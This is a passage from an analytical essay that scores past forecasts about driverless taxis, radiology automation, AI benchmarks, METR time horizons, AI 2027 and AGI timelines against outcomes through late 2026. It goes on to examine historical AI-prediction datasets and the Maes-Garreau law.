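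Roadworks on motorways have caused more serious trouble. Waymo stopped driving on motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, and Waymo suspended motorway rides for customers everywhere, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Because motorways are usually simpler to drive on than city streets, it is easy to underestimate how much depends on handling unusual situations like these.

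### Driverless taxis in 2026

In 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle. The authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets, and General Motors suspended the Cruise service late that year. In January 2024, sceptics could feel "ultimately validated", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) put it. General Motors disbanded the service in late 2024.

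Waymo carried on, growing from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to a reported total of more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, and by December Waymo was in 15 markets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces city-by-city estimates from Bloomberg that add up to more than 3,600 cars, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Although the missed dates of 2017 to 2021 were good evidence that the forecasters had been too confident, they were poor evidence that the technology would never work.

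The service is still small, with Waymo driving about one in 15,000 of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Gartner's 2015 forecast that self-driving cars would be mainstream within ten years therefore also failed. It isn't clear that the business can make money. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove from July to September 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

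Brooks's main objection is that people still help the cars. Waymo employs remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The company says in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that these workers advise a car when its software requests help, but do not steer it. Only a response team in the United States can move a car, and only after the car has stopped. Gig workers also earn about $20 per job for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

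In March 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation of seven companies and criticised a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance. Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Data from California's regulator show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, about one every 200 miles. Brooks had written that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The regulator's count may leave out requests for help that a car sends without stopping, but one person could not drive 43 cars, so the assistants are not secretly driving them. Brooks's objection has some merit under the strict definition of Level 4, though most passengers would call the taxis driverless.

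### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists some of his predictions about cars and AI.

| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | No earlier than 2032 | Too pessimistic; Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 |
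| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Likely to hold |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Almost certain to hold; under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city has; Brooks now doubts the later date |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts language models, from 2023 |

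In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. They did far better than the executives' predictions, but only an early arrival can prove a "no earlier than" prediction wrong, and the same is true of Gartner's "more than ten years" for self-driving cars. Brooks's predictions with a latest date are better tests of whether he knew when things would happen.

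Brooks was also a generous judge in places. Language models were the next big thing in AI, but they are a form of deep learning, not something beyond it. Brooks himself describes them as built on the same networks with many more layers.

Brooks's clearest error was his 2032 prediction for the taxi service. He admits that Waymo "looks and feels like this" eight years before that date, but classes the result as "hemming and hawing" because of the remote staff. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) lets services with remote staff count toward his prediction about 50 cities. By that looser standard, his taxi prediction was wrong.

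In that update, Brooks also declares his 50-city prediction safe, about 18 months early. He expected Waymo to have ten cities by the end of 2026, which would require fivefold growth in 2027. With 15 cities, it needs to grow a little more than threefold, and it has just tripled in a year. Brooks will probably be right, since he has heard of no plan to open in so many places, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

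### Hinton's advice on radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists now, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or by 2021. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years," which would extend the deadline to 2026. Later accounts often leave out this hedge.

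The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software would learn to diagnose from images. But whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depends on how many patients need scans, what else radiologists do and what the law requires, and he had no special knowledge of these.

Hinton corrected himself in an email that Lohr (2025) quotes in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. He wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images within a few years. This forecast is sensible, but it differs from his 2016 position because it still includes radiologists, whom he had then advised people to stop training.

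The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 advertised jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The platform profits from vacancies and may have counted some twice, but rising pay also suggests a shortage. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, the number of radiologists has grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast.

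Following his advice would have led to a shortage of radiologists. Specialist training takes five or six years, so if nobody had started after 2016, no new radiologists would have qualified after about 2021. If a career lasts 30 years, about one in 30 radiologists leaves each year, so by 2026 there would have been about a sixth fewer than in 2021. Between 2018 and early 2025, their caseload rose by 25%.

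### Reading a scan and doing the job

By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 AI applications for medical use, about three-quarters of them for radiology. The radiologist Charles Kahn told Lohr that most "look for one thing". One of the Mayo Clinic's tools measures the volume of a kidney, which used to take a doctor 15 to 30 minutes with an on-screen ruler. Others flag likely blood clots or sort images so that the radiologist looks at the most suspicious ones first.

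A hospital cannot replace a radiologist by buying enough of these tools. Suppose a scan could reveal any of 200 conditions, and the hospital has a separate program for each that wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of healthy patients. A healthy patient would set off ten false alarms on average, or two if the rate were 1%. Someone has to decide which alarms matter given the patient's medical history, and that is much of what a radiologist does when reading a scan. A program can therefore beat doctors in a test on one disease and still be unable to take over reading scans.

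Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists advise surgeons and other doctors, talk to patients and monitor them, and some carry out procedures. Suppose they spend half their time reading scans and software cuts that time by half. Each patient then takes 25% less work, but if there are 25% more patients, a hospital that needed 100 radiologists still needs 94. Cheaper and faster scanning is one reason for the extra patients. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that coding agents will replace programmers, whose work includes more than writing code.

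Some of the remaining obstacles are legal and financial. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if software working alone missed a tumour. These obstacles would keep radiologists employed for a while even if a program read every scan better than they did. Employment figures therefore refute Hinton's advice more clearly than his narrower claim about images. Testing that claim would require giving software and radiologists the same ordinary scans, with no hint of what to look for, and comparing everything each found and missed.

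## Forecasts about language models, 2020 to 2026

Many forecasts about language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, specify a test and a date, so they are easier to score than Hinton's claim about radiology. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast scores on the hardest tests would rise. Over the same period, some company leaders and developers predicted human-level AI by dates that have passed without it.

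### Competition mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark. Steinhardt's group had compiled one of the four, MATH, from mathematics competition problems. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

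Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high.

The error was partly bad luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7% and the same forecast would have been too high. But a day's delay cannot explain the size of the error in a forecast of the 2026 score, for which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

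On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best model scored 68%, compared with the 57% the forecasters expected. But systems improved somewhat more slowly than forecast at recognising images that someone had altered to fool them.

Forecasters did better the next year, because seeing one big jump had taught many of them to allow for another. Steinhardt entered his own forecasts, and he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his range. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

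### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the tournament's subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on all kinds of questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that later occurred, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

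| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on language models improving quickly, so the real advantage is much smaller. Both groups clearly expected too little progress.

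The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

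Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts gave 9%. AGI is another name for human-level AI, though definitions differ.

### Five problems out of fifteen

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked the panel for forecasts on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of problems from programming contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model scored 0% on hard problems.

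The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the panel's question will resolve at 33% or higher.

The result comes from one set of 15 problems from the third quarter of 2025, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the question counts the best of many models, so the result may well be luck. A commenter on the institute's post adds that the four leading models had already solved one problem each and three different problems between them, or 20% of the set. The organisers also keep changing the problems, and GPT-5.2 might score lower on another set. The forecast was too low, but the result is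 weak evidence that the experts were five years behind.

### Human-level AI by 2025

Forecasts that overestimated progress are also easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts with verdicts, quotes Elon Musk writing in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The collection rates this mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof-checking program as competently as he could. This was a far better test than Musk's, and the forecast was false.

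The same collection includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. No model solved one that year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on the institute's panel also gave 60%, but for AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040.

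On 26 November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check is strong evidence that the proof is correct if the formal statement matches the real problem, but the prize's organisers also require publication and a two-year wait.

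If the proof stands, McLau named the wrong company and missed the year by less than eleven months. The panel's forecast would count as correct, since the event came before 2040, but the experts probably underestimated the chance that it would happen within a year or two.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He gave no probability and did not say whose code he meant.

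Anthropic's own figures are the most favourable test of Amodei's forecast. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right that the share would rise very fast, but May 2026 was eight months after his deadline for 90%, so his forecast was wrong for the software industry and probably for Anthropic too.

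The measure is also a poor guide to how much of the work Claude does. If an engineer spends a day deciding how a program should handle payments and Claude then writes all 500 lines in ten minutes, Claude's share of the code is 100%.

Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" for early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, after making the definition more precise so that the forecast could be tested.

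| Forecast | Stated probability | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021: best MATH score of 12.7% | Central estimate | June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Tournament 2022: AI reaches olympiad gold level | 2.3% and 8.6% | July 2025 | Happened |
| Musk 2024: AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" | 2025 | Mostly false |
| Taelin: AGI, as he defined it | None, but offered a bet | End of 2025 | Did not happen |
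| McLau: o-series model solves a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% | 2025 | Did not happen |
| Amodei 2025: AI writes 90% of code | None | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei 2025: AI writes essentially all code | "May" | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Panel 2025: best LiveCodeBench Pro Hard score of 14% | Median | End of 2026 | At least 33%, on 15 problems |
| Panel 2025: AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% | 2040 | Reported in November 2026 |

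### Time horizons

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, uses a measure meant to last longer:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people.
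4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

Task length always means the time a human would need to do the work. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and it fails at such tasks half of the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
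| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected a modelling error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

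Extrapolations from this series depend heavily on the period a forecaster chooses. In METR's January table, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 but only about every 196 days since 2019. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one.

The required success rate matters even more. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is only 3 hours 6 minutes. If its curve has the usual S-shape and passes through both points, the horizon is about 29 minutes at 95% success and 4 minutes at 99%. These last two figures are rough because they depend on the curve's exact shape, but they show why a company might not trust a model with a two-day job that nobody will check.

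In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, before the survey closed. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach about 12 hours by December.

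The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Together the two forecasts imply that horizons will double only about once every three years from 2027. That would be a drastic slowdown, although the two medians may come from different people.

### Test scores and useful work

Someone who doubts that AI will soon change the economy may still expect it to score highly on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes this point, but it also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. The benchmark forecasts above therefore only partly test people's views about when AI will be able to do most jobs.

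In November 2026 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. A benchmark needs tasks a program can mark, which favours neat problems over the messy ones people usually face. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he found much shorter horizons for real research tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

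Naam's data are closer to the work in question than METR's tasks, but they cover only a few months. They may also understate progress if staff give the models harder problems as the models improve. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming differ widely. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when allowed to use AI. In a later study, METR found that such developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but it thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, though they may well have overestimated.

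These differences matter for the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a simple way to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method is to take the present speed-up, subtract 1, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo used a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

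The table keeps his other assumptions and changes only the present speed-up.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's later study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's later study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

Outside programming, agents still fail at long practical jobs. *Hurtling through 2026* forecast that AI would not be able to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests without help, including finding the venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping the seating chart. The forecast still held when it was checked during the year, even though such a service would have had plenty of customers.

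Forecasters in a survey about 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, though they overestimated progress on one benchmark. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the result was 81%. The revenue shows that buyers find the models worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much of anyone's job the models can do.

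### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story published that April. It describes month by month how a fictional company might automate its own programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. It has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

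Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a forecast of superintelligence by that year. Eli Lifland and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the scenario's first big milestone, was 2030. If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, the scenario's timing will have been wrong, but Lifland's own forecast will not have failed.

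Because the story contains many numbers, the group could compare it with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
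- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32 months, so the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the group expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

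The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their score depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and this gave a lower score. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the model they meant to use, and 66% when compared with the graph they published, which contained an error.

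In August 2026 the group revised its estimate to 70–90% and used 75% for its calculations. It had also dropped some older predictions. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been well behind schedule, would by itself raise the average. But the group also dropped predictions about computing power that had been mostly on schedule, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects faster progress. The story's prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 appears to have been wrong.

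### The automated research intern

OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had one, which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast came true on time according to OpenAI's own definition and measurements.

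Some outside evidence supports the claim. P-Zero Research gave AI models eight tasks from real AI development and compared their results with those of 24 human experts. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test covers designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing which problem to study.

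Other evidence suggests that the intern needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported in September that a person still had to step in on more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam's figures on OpenAI's internal work also count against a broad reading of the claim. OpenAI may have met the narrow definition, which allows for human direction, but an intern that often needs help within a working day is less useful than the name suggests.

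A larger claim followed on 5 November, when METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

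Outsiders cannot check this properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report as proprietary. METR also depends on the company for access. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Epoch AI's index of capability across the industry grew at a steady rate of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, but Anthropic could have sped up internally before its newest work appeared in released models.

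### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016 their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2061 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, published in January 2024.

The researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between this date and their 2047 date for every task suggests that they had no settled picture of what would happen, so the 2047 date deserves less weight than the number of respondents implies.

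Over about four years, the average estimate on Metaculus of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Of the two main Metaculus questions, the one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass several tests, including a video game and a school mathematics exam. The stricter question also requires it to assemble a model car.

The institute's 2026 panel used a much more demanding definition. An AGI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% of 50%), though news reports can easily give it as 50%.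 Judging by the panel's other answers, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

| Source and date of forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
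| Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026: experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026: superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Much of the 23-year gap between the institute's experts and the AI Futures Project exists because they were forecasting different things. An AI researcher counts as superhuman if a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. An AI could meet that standard and still be worse than a good lawyer at much of a lawyer's work. The groups also disagree about speed, since the AI Futures Project expects such a researcher to improve AI so quickly that the other abilities soon follow.

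The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. By April Kokotajlo had brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a system likely in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They had published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

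thezvi took METR's report seriously but did not go as far, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought forecasters should have made much of their revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not revise in a predictable direction. AI Impacts' respondents, Metaculus users and, in 2026, the AI Futures Project mostly moved their dates earlier, which suggests that they had been slow to react, though a run of surprising news would produce the same pattern.

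## How often past technology forecasts came true

Forecasts usually become famous for being badly wrong or surprisingly right, so Simon's chess prediction and Hinton's advice about radiologists are poor evidence of how often technology forecasts come true. A large set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out would be better evidence. Researchers have collected several large sets, some about AI and some about technology in general, though none is free of selection.

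### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In a literature search done for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the dates in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, since they could mean a deadline 30 years away or a range whose midpoint was only 15 years away.

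The 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive disagreed widely, often by fifty years, but 34 of them put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant and late enough that nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts favour this range.

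Because of a classification error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts had made nearly the same predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. Moravec, Good and Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote Life's article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

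Armstrong then compared four groups that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had defined by what people worked on.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but researchers who work on general AI do seem to expect it sooner than the other groups. This may be because they know more about it, or because they were already optimistic when they chose the work.

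### The predictions that had failed

By 2012, the dates given in 15 of the 95 predictions had passed. Armstrong and Sotala found that these predictions had been made about as far in advance as the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people forecast human-level AI, with ten expecting it in 10 years, ten in 20 and ten in 30. By 2012, all thirty forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with twenty from 1990 and ten from 2000. Half of these 60 failures looked only 10 years ahead, compared with a third of all the forecasts, because short forecasts fail first, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. Armstrong and Sotala found that real failed forecasts look just like the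 whole set, so people's habits probably did change.

AI Impacts compared old predictions with new ones and found that people looked about equally far ahead before and after 2000. The only clear exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

People who always expect AI in about the same number of years may be ignoring what has happened in the meantime, but there is also an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and never learns anything to change that figure, will always give a median date 20 years away.

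### The Maes-Garreau law

Another theory is that forecasters expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to Brooks, she had collected public predictions of uploading and found that each forecaster expected it at around the time he would turn seventy. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime.

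Maes did not keep her data, so nobody can check them. Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that he lived to 100. Half is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, especially when the assumed lifespan is so long.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, that people predict human-level AI will arrive right at the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Sotala also tested a version closer to Kelly's. Assuming everyone lives to 80, 31 of 65 predictions, slightly less than half, put AI within the forecaster's lifetime.

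AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero, between people's age and how long they predicted AI would take. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, older people would predict much shorter waits, with a 60-year-old saying 20 years and a 30-year-old saying 50.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for uploading because uploading, unlike human-level AI by itself, would save the forecaster from death. The only evidence that it does is Maes's data, which has been lost.

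### Whose predictions are in the collection

Before using the 95 predictions, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some that Wang and Potter had missed, and ended up with 65. These still came from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser writes that about 70% of them came from three groups. Five were by the first AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, mostly through mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

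Muehlhauser's counts add up to 75, so at least one of them is wrong. If there were 19 others instead of 29, the total would be 65 and the three groups would make up 71% of it, which fits his summary.

The collection's narrowness matters more than the slip. The futurists read and answered one another for years, so their 18 predictions count as far fewer than 18 independent opinions. Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, where people working for MIRI would easily find them. Muehlhauser found several predictions in his own reading that were missing from the collection. The collection also has only three predictions from 1971 to 1992, the period of the expert system boom.

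The collection of predictions is useful for testing simple theories such as the Maes-Garreau law. It can't provide a meaningful hit rate, because the predicted event hasn't happened yet, so every prediction that has come due is necessarily wrong.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

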